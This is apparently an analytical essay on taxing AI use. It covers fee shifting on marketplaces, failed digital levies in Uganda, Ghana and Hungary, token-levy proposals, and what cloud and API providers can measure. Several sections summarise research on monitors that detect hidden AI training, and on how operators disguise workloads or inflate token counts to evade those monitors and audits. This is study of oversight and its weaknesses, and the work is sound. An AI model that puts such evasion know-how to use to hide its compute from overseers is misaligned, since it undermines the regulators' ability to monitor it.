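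The estimate is rough. It takes 60 percent of $575 billion as the value of third-party sales in the United States, but $575 billion was Amazon's worldwide revenue in 2023, including its cloud business. The paper presents the calculation as evidence that the incentive is large, and leaves out how buyers might react to a new fee.

They are puzzled that most large platforms, including Amazon, eBay and Etsy, have not made the switch since *Wayfair* and still charge sellers. They suggest several possible reasons. Buyers may resent a fee that appears at checkout, and a 2025 federal rule on fee transparency has drawn attention to these "junk fees". Companies may have kept the fees they started with. Charging both sides could also be expensive to administer, and a visible fee might drive away more buyers than the tax saving attracts.

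Their example suggests another reason. The platform receives $20 under either arrangement, so it gains only if the lower total brings in more buyers. In the Amazon estimate, the company keeps about a sixth of the benefit but would take all the blame if customers disliked the new fee. That seems a bad deal for a business whose customers are used to paying the listed price plus tax.

Patreon, a website where fans make regular payments to artists and writers, proposed such a switch in December 2017, which would have moved most of its commission from creators to their supporters. Supporters cancelled subscriptions in protest, and Patreon abandoned the plan within days. Growth resumed, but neither the number of supporters nor creators' earnings returned to its earlier trend. The proposal predated *Wayfair*, so it was not a response to the new tax laws. Unlike the sellers in the example above,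 creators had not lowered their prices to offset the fee, so supporters would have paid more.

Airbnb has moved in the opposite direction. It usually charged hosts 3 percent and guests about 14 percent. In December 2020 it began testing a single 15 percent fee on hosts in some regions. For a night listed at $137, the old fees left the host with about $133 and cost the guest about $156 before tax. Under the new fee, a host has to list the night at about $156 to keep the same $133. Airbnb earns about $23 either way, but the tax applies to $156 instead of $137. At the average lodging tax of 11.22 percent in the 2021 Airbnb study, that adds about $2.17 in tax a night.

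Tremblay and Mummalaneni calculate that full adoption in the United States would cost Airbnb over $30 million a month. They count the drop from 17 to 15 percent as lost revenue, but 15 percent of the higher price would bring in about as much as the old fees. If hosts raised their prices in this way, guests would pay most of the extra tax, roughly $26 million a month across two million listings. Airbnb would have little reason to object, which may help explain why it was willing to make the change.

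A state can stop this kind of avoidance by taxing the total at checkout, including fees. A proposed interpretation of Texas law would move toward this, and the rules for peer-to-peer car rental already tax buyers' fees. A token levy would need a similar provision, because if it applied only to the price of tokens, an API provider could halve that price and charge a monthly access fee instead.

### Three levies that ended early

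Uganda, Ghana and Hungary tried to tax digital activity through the companies that carried it. Their levies resemble a token levy more than sales tax does, because they applied to the use of a digital service and fell on ordinary users.

| | Uganda | Ghana | Hungary |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it taxed | Access to social media | Electronic transfers of money | Internet data |
| Rate | 200 shillings a day (about 5 US cents) | 1.5%, later 1% | 150 forints per gigabyte (about 60 US cents) |
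| Collector | Mobile networks | Mobile money operators and banks | Internet providers |
| Expected revenue | 284 billion shillings in the first year | 6.9 billion cedis in 2022 | 20 billion forints a year |
| Actual revenue | About 50 billion shillings | About 0.6 billion cedis | None |
| In force | July 2018 to June 2021 | May 2022 to April 2025 | Never |

Networks in Uganda blocked Facebook, WhatsApp, Twitter and similar services until the user paid that day's tax through a mobile money account. President Museveni had complained that social media encouraged gossip, so the government wanted the tax to discourage use as well as raise money. These aims conflict, since a person who gives up social media pays no tax.

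Many Ugandans instead installed a virtual private network (VPN), an app that encrypts a phone's traffic to hide the sites being visited from the network. Others used office Wi-Fi or went online less. Internet subscriptions fell by about 2.5 million in the three months after the tax began, according to Uganda's communications regulator. Police broke up street protests against the tax.

A person who paid every day would have paid 73,000 shillings a year. The government's forecast therefore assumed revenue equivalent to about 3.9 million people paying daily, but the revenue authority collected about 17 percent of its target, equivalent to fewer than 700,000. In July 2021 the government replaced the tax with a 12 percent duty on internet data, which the networks add to the price of a data bundle. A VPN hides which sites a person visits but still uses data, so using one does not avoid the new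 duty.

Ghana's levy applied to money sent by phone or between bank accounts. Many Ghanaians use mobile money in place of a bank account, so the levy affected shopkeepers and families as well as large firms. The first 100 cedis a person sent each day were exempt and the rest was taxed at 1.5 percent, so someone who sent 300 cedis in a day would pay 3 cedis. The operator deducted the levy automatically, so users could not make a taxable transfer without paying it.

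Users could still go back to cash, or spread their transfers over several days to stay within the exemption. Within three months of the levy's start, the government had cut its revenue forecast for 2022 by more than 90 percent. Part of the shortfall arose because the rate was lower than the 1.75 percent originally planned and the levy ran for only eight months of the year. Adjusting the original forecast for both still gives around 4 billion cedis, more than six times what the levy raised. Some of that gap probably reflects an unrealistic forecast, so it does not measure how much of the levy people avoided.

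The levy was unpopular from the beginning. Members of parliament physically fought over it in December 2021, and opposition members walked out before the final vote in March 2022. The government lowered the rate to 1 percent in January 2023. The opposition promised to abolish the levy, won the December 2024 election and repealed it the following spring.

In October 2014, Hungary's government published a bill that would have charged internet providers 150 forints for each gigabyte of data they carried, or 450 forints for a 3-gigabyte film. The government said that providers would bear the cost, but customers expected to see it on their bills. Tens of thousands of people marched in Budapest on October 26, and some threw old computer equipment at the ruling party's headquarters. The party offered to cap the tax at 700 forints a month for individuals, but an even larger crowd turned out on October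 28. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán withdrew the proposal on October 31, ten days after the government published it.

### Failures of collection and failures of consent

Such a levy can fail at collection, when people use the taxed service without paying. It can also fail because people are unwilling to have the tax at all, which even perfect collection would not prevent.

Uganda's social media tax failed mainly at collection. The networks that collected it were few, large and easy to supervise, but they could not see the activity they had to tax. The government kept the same collectors and introduced a duty on something they could measure. The new duty is easier to collect but less precise, because it also taxes people who never use social media.

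In Ghana, collection worked reasonably well on the transfers people still made. The levy raised little because people could easily use cash instead, and it ended because voters chose a party that had promised to remove it. Better collection would not have changed either outcome. Hungary never began collecting its internet tax. Internet providers could probably have counted gigabytes accurately enough, but the public objected to the tax itself.

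The American marketplace laws were easier to introduce because they mostly enforced a tax buyers already owed. The levies in Uganda, Ghana and Hungary were new charges on everyday activities, and a token levy would be new in the same way. Even a reporting rule that creates no new tax can run into trouble when it reaches millions of ordinary people, as Congress found with the $600 threshold for Form 1099-K.

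Ghana's lower rate and Hungary's monthly cap made the levies cheaper for most users, but these concessions came too late to help because people were already arguing about whether the levies should exist.

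## What can cloud and API providers measure?

A tax or a reporting duty needs a unit of measurement. Filling stations count gallons and Airbnb counts nights, and those units mean the same thing to the seller, the buyer and the tax authority. AI use has no common unit. Each company in the supply chain bills in its own unit and can't easily work out another company's figures from its own.

### What each company can see

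A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, because it bills for them. According to Heim and colleagues, it usually also knows the customer's name, billing address, payment details and the IP addresses used to log in. It measures how much power the machines draw and how much data passes between them to keep the data centre running, and some providers also record how busy each chip is. Customers can hardly hide how many chips they rent, though they might give a false name.

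The cloud provider does not normally look at the customer's code or data, so it doesn't see the prompts or replies and has no count of tokens. Irwin and colleagues want governments to make cloud providers log tokens. But the software that counts tokens usually belongs to the AI company, so the cloud provider would mostly be recording that company's own figure.

An API provider has to process each prompt to generate a reply, so it handles the full text of both and can count the tokens on every account. It knows much less about what the customer does with the reply.

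When people use a model through a reseller, the API provider can't see who they are or which country they are in. Location matters for the levy that Irwin and colleagues propose, whose revenue would go to the country where people use the AI. The users can't see which model answers them, because the reseller decides where to send each request (*KBF*, 2026).

Unofficial resellers, known as "shadow APIs", serve people kept from the official service by high prices, payment barriers or regional restrictions. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three and found that they often behaved differently from the official services. Some endpoints, the addresses where customers send requests, showed signs of running a different model from the one advertised. A government could hardly rely on such a business to report its users accurately, since many of those users came to get around restrictions.

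| Company | What it can normally see | What it often cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Chips, hours, power, volume of network traffic | Prompts, replies, tokens |
| API provider | Accounts, tokens, prompts and replies | Users who come through a reseller |
| Reseller | Its own customers, their requests and their bills | How the model produced a reply |

### Telling training from inference

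A token levy would apply only to inference, while many proposed safety rules apply to training. An authority relying on a cloud provider's records would therefore need to know which one a customer's chips were running. The provider can often tell without reading the customer's data, because training and inference load the machines differently.

During training, the model makes a prediction, then software calculates how to adjust the model's parameters and updates them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) notes that calculating the adjustments takes about twice as much computation as the prediction. Training therefore uses roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. In a large training run, thousands of chips also stay steadily busy, exchange results in a regular pattern and send little data to the internet.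 The load from inference is less regular because it depends on when requests arrive.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes high numerical precision as an unreliable sign that a workload is training rather than inference, because developers have trained large models at low precision. Watching for repeated changes to the model's parameters in memory might work better, but the report estimates that this method will take up to three years to develop.

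Heim and colleagues cite earlier research in which software classified AI workloads with 95 percent accuracy. They warn that a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Customers' workloads are also more varied than those researchers run themselves.

Rahman and Tajdari did better with nine readings that Nvidia chips provide as standard, including power, temperature and memory use. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It correctly identified 98.9 percent of training and mislabeled 3.06 percent of other work as training.

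Even at these error rates, most flags in a large data centre could be wrong. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were training, the classifier would correctly flag about 99 of them, but it would also flag about 303 of the other 9,900, so about three out of four flags would be wrong. The published rates are for 30-second samples, and a provider could reduce the errors by combining many samples from the same job. This would help less if the same unusual jobs kept triggering the classifier.

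Detection is harder when a customer disguises its work. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the most difficult disguised workloads, which were of a kind new to the classifier. Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide, and the classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of it. This is reassuring for safety rules because the most capable models need far more than one chip.

A company avoiding a token levy would want its inference to look like training or something unrelated to AI. This is the reverse of avoiding a rule on training, where the company wants its training to look like inference. Rahman and Tajdari tested only disguised training, so their detection rates can't be applied to evasion of the levy.

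### When the operator is the one under scrutiny

A cloud provider can generally trust its own readings when it checks a customer. But when the provider and the AI company are the same firm, a government can't rely on those readings in the same way, so researchers have tried sensors that an inspector would own.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data. They used 930 recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work.

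*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) takes a different approach on the same type of chip. The operator declares what the chip will do, the inspector records the electrical pattern of that work, and software flags anything that looks different. The software flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second samples that contained training, without having learned from any examples of training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a data centre with sensors on all of its 10,000 chips would have about 27,000 false alarms a day, which inspectors would need to combine or filter. The method also depends on the original recording being complete and honest.

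One meter for a whole data centre would be much easier to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that looks for the rhythm of large training runs, whose power use rises and falls about once a second. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the meter detected at least 96 percent of runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. When the operator used the best way of hiding it they found, a day of monitoring still detected 87 percent of runs, and training needed about 93 percent more computation for the same result.

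These results come from a model of a data centre, not a real one. The meter also detects training only by its rhythm, so other work with a similar cycle would set it off. A tax authority could use a power sensor to estimate how much of a site was busy with inference, but not how much the company sold, because power sensors can't count tokens.

### What encryption removes from view

Customers can encrypt data in storage and in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt the data to work on it. Confidential computing protects data during this stage too, by processing it in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. Nvidia's H100 and many modern Intel and AMD processors have one.

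This keeps prompts, replies and the model's parameters from the cloud provider. The provider can still see how many chips the customer rents, how long it keeps them and how much power they draw, so most of what it could report about its customers would still be available.

The same hardware could also allow new checks. It can produce evidence of which software ran, so an AI company might prove a fact about its work without revealing the data. In principle, approved software could count tokens inside the sealed area and send the tax authority only the total. When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had fully tested such methods in commercial use.

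### The token as a unit

Each AI model comes with a tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Tokenizers have different vocabularies, so they split the same sentence differently. They also tend to need more tokens for languages that were rare in the text from which their developers built the vocabulary. Here is an invented example, with a Finnish translation in the last row:

| Tokenizer and language | How it splits the sentence | Tokens |
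|---|---|---|
| First tokenizer, English | The / invoices / were / unreadable / . | 5 |
| Second tokenizer, English | The / inv / oices / were / un / read / able / . | 8 |
| First tokenizer, Finnish | Lask / ut / ol / ivat / luk / uk / elv / ott / omia / . | 10 |

Under a fixed tax per token, the second company would owe 60 percent more than the first for the same English sentence. A tax on the price of tokens mostly avoids this, because customers can compare what the two companies charge for the same work. It would not help the Finnish customer, who pays twice as much as the English one before tax and would therefore pay twice as much tax. Irwin and colleagues suggest different rates for different languages and model families, but the authority would then have to know which language and model each customer used.

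A single tokenizer can also represent the same text in several ways. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* gives the example of a model that answers "Tangier, Morocco" and produces "Morocco" as one token. The provider could claim that the model had produced "Mor", "oc" and "co" and bill for three tokens, and the customer would see the same answer.

### Tokens that the customer never sees

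Many models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Providers usually show the customer only a summary of it or nothing at all, partly because competitors could train their own models on the full text. Providers still charge for the hidden tokens, which often account for most of the cost, according to *CoIn* (2025). *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation as saying that reasoning tokens "are billed as output tokens", and shows a request that used 2,624 of them.

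A customer can't check the number of hidden tokens without seeing the hidden text. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls overstating this number "token inflation" and argues that an audit should check both that the number is plausible and that the hidden tokens contributed to the answer. A tax authority would need only the number. If a provider makes its model produce needlessly long text and charges the customer for it, the customer has reason to complain, but the government still receives the right tax on the sale.

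### Auditing the count

The statistical test in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* works on visible text. An auditor sends the provider a series of questions. For each reply, the auditor uses the model's own probabilities to estimate how many tokens the model would normally need to produce that exact text, and compares the estimate with the number reported. The differences feed into a running score, which starts at 1:

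*new score = old score × (1 + weight × (reported tokens − expected tokens))*

If the provider is honest, the differences average out to zero and the score has no tendency to rise, but it grows exponentially if the provider overstates its counts. The auditor flags the provider once the score passes 20, which keeps the chance of ever flagging an honest provider below 5 percent.

For one small model, the weight was 0.07. If a provider added exactly three tokens to every reply and the estimates were perfect, the score would grow by 21 percent with each reply and pass 20 after 16 replies. With one extra token per reply, it would take 45 replies. Actual estimates are noisy, but the test still detected dishonest providers within about 70 replies. It flagged no honest provider in 150 audits of each of three models. All the providers were simulated, and the models were small and open-weight.

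For a tax authority, the main problem is that the test detects only overstatement. A company that understated its tokens would push the score towards zero and probably never be flagged. An auditor could reverse the subtraction to detect understatement, but a tax return would probably give only a total for the period, and the test needs a token count for each reply.

Customers' bills may be a better check on understatement. If a company bills its customers for ten million tokens and declares six million, an authority that collects enough invoices can find the gap. Business customers generally keep invoices to support their own tax returns. Subscribers who pay a flat monthly fee may never receive a token count, so this check would miss their usage.

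Two other audits check hidden reasoning. Under *CoIn*, the provider gives a trusted auditor digital fingerprints of the hidden tokens, which the auditor uses to check the token count and test whether the reasoning relates to the answer. *CoIn* detected inflated counts up to 94.7 percent of the time. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* instead estimates the amount of reasoning from the question and the answer. This requires less from the provider but is bound to be imprecise, since a one-word answer can follow a little reasoning or a lot.

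*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a provider could overstate its token counts and still pass all three audits, because much of the evidence comes from the provider itself. The paper concludes that a reliable check needs evidence the provider does not control, which could come from trusted hardware, a cryptographic proof of the computation or a third party that reruns the requests. Rerunning requests takes about as much computation as the originals, so an auditor could practically rerun only a sample. Irwin and colleagues also regard checking token counts from outside as unsolved, and their proposal includes two fallback stages.

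### Auditing which model answered

A provider can also save money by serving a cheaper model than the one it advertises. This matters if a levy's rate depends on the model, or if a safety rule permits only approved models.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several ways to detect substitution, including training software to recognise a model's writing style. In earlier research, this method told different models apart about 98 percent of the time, and larger and smaller versions of the same model about 80 percent. Cai and colleagues used it to tell compressed models, which store their parameters less precisely and so cost less to run, from the originals. It was right about 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

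Asking the model what it is did not help much either. Models often named their family or developer, but they gave correct details, such as their size, less than 5 percent of the time. Statistically comparing many replies worked better for large models, but for smaller ones it usually caught fewer than 20 percent of substitutions. Comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to each token is more reliable, but four of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 did not disclose any.

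*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) adds that a good test has to look like ordinary use, because a dishonest provider that recognised the auditor could answer with the genuine model. The paper offers a test for open-weight models, where the auditor can run a genuine copy and compare its replies with the provider's.

*KBF* has the best results so far. It identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge and compares a reseller's replies with those of the official service. Across 16 commercial endpoints from eight model families, it caught all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense. It raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself, though so few comparisons can't rule out a false alarm rate as high as 17 percent. An authority could use this test to check resellers. It would be less useful for checking the original developer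 of a privately held model, because there is no other official service to compare the developer's replies with.

### Choosing what to count

A government could base a tax or reporting requirement on revenue, tokens, chip-hours, computing operations or electricity. Measures that track AI use more closely are generally harder to check.

| Measure | Who has the figure | Ease of checking | Closeness to actual use |
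|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Seller and its customers | Fairly easy, from invoices and bank records | Close for paid use, but misses free and internal use |
| Tokens | API provider | Hard, especially for hidden reasoning | Close, but varies with tokenizer and language |
| Chip-hours | Cloud provider | Easy if it is independent of the AI company | Loose, because chips differ and may sit idle |
| Computing operations | Cloud provider, as an estimate | Moderate | Close to the work done, less so to its value |
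| Electricity | Power company or meter owner | Easy for a whole site | Loose, because it includes cooling and other work |

Operations are the individual calculations that a chip performs, and some rules on training use them to set reporting thresholds. Heim and colleagues describe how a cloud provider can estimate them from its bills. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 chips for a day, and each can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. The most they could perform is:

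1,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 86,400 seconds ≈ 8.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations

If the chips run at 40 percent of their capacity on average, the estimate falls to about 3.5 × 10<sup>22</sup>. A provider can calculate the first figure from billing records alone, but for the second it needs data on how busy the chips were.

Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing operations because developers keep making models more efficient. If a model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens, and an improvement halves the operations needed, a tax on operations would fall by half for the same website, while a tax on tokens would stay the same. Hidden reasoning weakens this argument, because a new version of the model might need 500 reasoning tokens for the website where the old one needed 3,000, and a tax on tokens would then fall too.

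Revenue seems the best starting point for a tax. Authorities already know how to audit it, and a levy on a percentage of the price doesn't require an agreed definition of a token. Revenue works badly as a measure where AI has no separate price, for example when a software company includes it in a $30 office subscription or a firm runs a model for its own staff. The authority would then need a physical measure to estimate the value of the AI use.

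Chip-hours and electricity are more useful as a check on other figures than as a tax base. Suppose a company rents 100 chips for 30 days, and each can produce at most 1,000 tokens per second. Together they could produce about 259 billion tokens. If the company declares 5 billion, an auditor has good reason to ask what else the chips were doing. If it sold 100 billion and declares 80 billion, the auditor would probably not notice the underreporting, because differences in models, demand and idle time could explain a gap of that size.

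## Could providers collect a levy on each use of AI?

In 2026, researchers, business people and American politicians proposed taxes on AI tokens, AI revenue, or the receipts and electricity use of the data centres that run AI. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options for local, state and federal governments, and ten of the 34 would fall on data centres or cloud providers.

Most sponsors want the money for workers who lose their jobs to AI. About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to Ramzanali, so a company that replaces an employee with AI also shrinks the tax base. Supporters add that employers pay payroll tax on wages but not on AI, which gives them a reason to automate. Critics doubt that AI will displace as many workers as supporters expect, or think broader taxes would address the job losses better.

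A levy is attractive in practice because a few companies make most of the sales. The early United States relied on tariffs and excise taxes largely because it was easier to collect money at ports and distilleries than from every person and business, according to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026) from the Tax Foundation, a research group. The piece opposes taxing tokens, but large API providers would be convenient collection points for much the same reason. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, argues that AI companies already track their customers' usage for billing.

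### Who would pay, and on what

Irwin and colleagues would charge a percentage of the price of tokens, with 10 percent as their example. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, also suggests 10 percent, roughly what employers pay in payroll taxes. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, he expects the leading AI companies to add the tax to their customers' token charges. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested 3 percent of the revenue from model use.

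The investor Mark Cuban prefers a fixed levy of under 50 cents per million tokens, which commercial AI providers would pay. According to Digital Today, the plan exempts open-source models and models that people run on their own devices.

Under H.R. 10044, which Casar introduced in August 2026, a company would pay 2 percent of the value of its tokens or 3 percent of its AI revenue, whichever is more. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that both rates would rise with unemployment.

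Other politicians would tax the data centres where AI runs. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes Senator Ron Wyden's plan to tax the gross receipts of companies that operate US data centres, and Representative Andrea Salinas's bill for a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on the electricity that larger data centres use.

| Proposal | Who would pay the government | Tax base | Rate |
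|---|---|---|---|
| Irwin and colleagues | AI company, on the cloud provider's figures | Price of tokens for final consumption | 10% in their example |
| Weinberg | AI company, from a surcharge on customers | Token charges | 10% |
| Cuban | Commercial AI provider | Number of tokens | Under 50 cents per million |
| Casar's bill | Developers and sellers of large models | Token value or AI revenue, whichever gives more tax | 2% or 3% at low unemployment |
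| Wyden | Data-centre operator | Gross receipts | Not part of the August outline as Leddy describes it |
| Salinas | Data centres above 1 megawatt | Electricity | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour |

Only Irwin and colleagues propose having a separate company calculate the tax due. Under the other plans, companies would report their own sales, token counts or electricity use.

The electricity tax would be the easiest to verify because the authority could compare the operator's return with the power company's bills. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours and would owe about $8.8 million. Salinas expects $1.76 billion a year in total, which implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours. But the tax would apply to all of a data centre's computing, including work unrelated to AI, such as storing photos.

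### A fixed charge per token

A fixed charge has very different effects on cheap and expensive models. Suppose one model costs 25 cents per million tokens and another costs $25. These are round numbers for illustration, and the levy is at Cuban's ceiling:

| | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $0.25 | $25.00 |
| Levy of 50 cents per million | $0.50 | $0.50 |
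| Levy as a share of the price | 200% | 2% |
| For comparison, a 10% levy | $0.025 | $2.50 |

If the provider passed on the whole levy, the cheap model would cost three times as much and the expensive one hardly more than before. Customers who need only a cheap model are also likely to find it easiest to switch to an open-weight model on their own machines, which Cuban would not tax.

Falling prices would make this worse. The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026) summarises a critique by the economist David Friedman, who says token prices fell about 200-fold a year for two years. After one such year, a model that cost $10 per million tokens would cost 5 cents, and a levy of 50 cents per million tokens would rise from 5 percent of the price to 1,000 percent. Lawmakers could tie the levy to prices, but then revenue would fall with prices unless people used many more tokens.

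The same newsletter reports that token prices were rising in the spring of 2026. Both claims could be true if a given level of ability keeps getting cheaper while customers move to newer, more expensive models. Either way, a legislature would struggle to set a fixed charge that still made sense two years later, whereas a percentage levy would adjust automatically.

Friedman also objects that the charge would vary by language, since Mandarin takes two to three times as many tokens as English and some less common languages take 10 to 15 times as many.

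Some campaign proposals are too vague to compare. Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California, proposed charging "a fraction of a cent" for every unit of data that large AI companies process, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, proposed a fraction of a cent per token. A tenth of a cent per token would be $1,000 per million tokens, or 2,000 times Cuban's maximum, which is presumably far more than either candidate intended.

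Cuban forecasts about $10 billion a year at first. Raising that at the full 50 cents would take 20 quadrillion tokens a year (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). The newsletter writer ranbeer put the API market at around 1.5 quadrillion tokens a month in late 2025, or 18 quadrillion a year, which would bring in $9 billion. So the forecast is about right only if the United States could tax all of those tokens at the maximum rate and nobody used less AI as a result. Growth in use since 2025 might make up for some of the tokens it could not tax.

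### The two calculations in Casar's bill

The bill now before the U.S. Congress would make a company that develops a large model, modifies one or sells access to one calculate two amounts each year and pay the larger:

- *token amount = 2% × fair market value of the tokens it processed*
- *transaction amount = 3% × (revenue from AI services + certain dealings with related companies)*

These rates apply when the unemployment rate is 5 percent or less, on a measure that also counts people who have given up looking for work. If *T* is the value of the tokens and *R* is the total in the second pair of brackets, the token amount is larger only when:

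0.02 × *T* > 0.03 × *R*, or *T* > 1.5 × *R*

A company that sells all its tokens at market price has a *T* equal to its *R*, so it would pay on revenue. The token calculation matters only for a company that processes many tokens without being paid the market price for them. Here is one firm with $100 million in AI revenue, in three situations:

| Situation | Token value | 2% of token value | 3% of revenue | Tax due |
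|---|---|---|---|---|
| It sells every token at market price | $100m | $2.0m | $3.0m | $3.0m |
| It also gives away $40m worth to free users | $140m | $2.8m | $3.0m | $3.0m |
| It gives away $100m worth | $200m | $4.0m | $3.0m | $4.0m |

Subscriptions could have the same effect as free use. A customer who pays $20 a month and uses $50 worth of tokens adds 60 cents to the transaction amount and $1 to the token amount. Light users would partly cancel this out, because the calculation uses the company's total for the year.

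For many companies, then, this token tax would really be a 3 percent tax on revenue, which is easier to audit.

Casar told the *New York Times*, in an interview that TaxProf Blog excerpts, that the bill taxes the higher measure to stop companies from gaming the system by redefining tokens. This worry applies more to a fixed charge such as Cuban's. If a company redefines its tokens to have twice as many at half the price, their total value stays the same.

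The same point addresses an objection from Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a policy group. He told Bloomberg Government that a tax is in trouble if nobody can say what one token is. Valuing tokens that nobody buys is a harder problem, because free or internal use leaves no invoice to check. The bill would therefore be easiest to enforce when a company's tax is based on revenue and hardest when it is based on tokens.

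In May, Casar had proposed measuring computing power alongside tokens. That would give the authority some evidence about free use.

The Treasury would write the detailed rules with the Commerce and Labor departments, and the levy on unsold tokens would depend heavily on how those rules valued them. A company might argue for its lowest bulk price, while the tax authority might prefer the published price. The bill is far from becoming law, and it will lapse when the current U.S. Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

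### The three-stage audit

Irwin and colleagues assume that some AI companies will understate their token counts to save tax. They would require the cloud provider to check the figures in up to three stages.

The cloud provider would try to verify the company's reported count from outside the model by comparing it with the provider's logs. Current methods can't do this reliably when the company controls most of the evidence. Irwin and colleagues suggest research on watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in a model's output, and on counting tokens inside sealed parts of a processor.

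If the outside check failed, the company would pay a norm rate, which depends on the average number of tokens its kind of model uses. The idea comes from Norway, which has used norms to tax its oil industry. Suppose a commission found that one model averages 2,000 tokens per request. A company that reported 10 million requests but only 5 billion tokens, or 500 per request, could then owe tax on 20 billion tokens.

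An average is a weak guide because one request may translate a sentence while another sets off hours of programming. Companies with mostly short requests would pay too much, and those with long ones would pay too little if nobody could verify their counts. The commission could give companies a reason to prove their real numbers by setting the norm well above the average.

As a last resort, the law would make the company show outside auditors how its model generated the replies. This should establish the count, but companies would resist it to protect their trade secrets. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two stages are unsolved problems, so a levy would currently need these audits.

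A levy charged as a percentage of sales may not require token audits. If a company bills its customers $10 million for tokens, it owes $1 million at a 10 percent rate, even if it inflated the token count behind the bills. Audits become necessary only when tokens have no price or the rate varies by model and language. A single rate would make the levy much easier to collect, though less precise.

### When one company owns both the cloud and the model

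Under this scheme, a company that owns both the model and the data centre would audit itself, so an outside auditor would have to repeat the work.

Casar's bill deals with part of this problem by counting some dealings between related companies as revenue. But a company can choose what price to record when one of its divisions supplies another. Suppose an AI division sells tokens worth $100 million to outsiders and supplies its own search division with another $50 million worth, which it records at $5 million:

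| | Internal tokens recorded at $5m | Internal tokens recorded at $50m |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of transactions | $3.15m | $4.50m |
| 2% of token value | $3.00m | $3.00m |
| Tax due | $3.15m | $4.50m |

The low internal price saves the company $1.35 million, and the token calculation doesn't prevent this because it uses a lower rate. Setting both rates at 3 percent would close this gap. Alternatively, the Treasury could require companies to use market prices for internal dealings, as tax authorities commonly do for trade within multinational groups. That would be fairly easy for a model the company also sells to the public, but much harder for one it keeps for its own products.

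### Business customers

The proposals differ on whether businesses should pay. Irwin and colleagues would exempt business use, while Steyer's campaign said its tax would apply to large companies, not consumers. Casar has argued for a higher rate on AI that big corporations use.

Economists generally prefer to tax final consumption. According to TaxProf Blog, Lee Lockwood of the University of Virginia would accept a tax on using ChatGPT to write a love letter, but not on using it to build an advertising campaign. A tax on business use raises the cost of everything a business makes with AI. Gordon and Patel make this objection to token taxes in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, and the Cato Institute (2026) makes the same objection to taxes on chips and data centres.

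The tax can also build up along a supply chain. If an API provider pays 3 percent on tokens it sells to a reseller for $100, and the reseller pays 3 percent when it resells them for $110, the government collects $6.30 on the same tokens. Casar's bill covers companies that sell access to a model as well as those that develop one, so to avoid this it would need a credit for tax already paid.

Exempting businesses would avoid the extra cost, but a freelance copywriter might use one account to write both a love letter and an advertising campaign. Taxing only businesses would miss any employees who use personal subscriptions for work.

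About 170 countries have a VAT, which sellers charge to businesses and consumers alike. If the rate is 20 percent, a business that buys AI services for $100 pays $120 and later claims the $20 back through its own VAT return, which a consumer can't do. The provider therefore does not have to judge what the AI is for, and the tax authority can check the claim against the rest of the business's accounts.

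Irwin and colleagues draw on the economic work of Anton Korinek and Lockwood, who, according to The AI Daily Brief, favour a tax on consumers within existing VAT and sales tax systems. In a country with VAT, a token levy could be little more than a higher VAT rate for AI services. Muresianu points out in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel* that the United States is the only developed country without a VAT. An American exemption would therefore probably have to rely on certificates like those that sellers find burdensome under state sales taxes.

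### Where the customer is

Irwin and colleagues want each country to tax the AI that people use there, so that countries without their own AI companies also receive revenue. A state or city that tried to do the same could run into legal trouble, as Chicago's experience suggests.

Chicago already taxes cloud services. Its personal property lease transaction tax covers rentals of cars and equipment, and the city also applies it when a customer pays to use a provider's computers remotely. The rate rose from 9 to 11 percent in January 2025 and to 15 percent a year later. The customer owes the tax, and the provider normally adds it to the bill. Because the tax is a percentage of the price, the provider does not need to measure anything new to calculate it.

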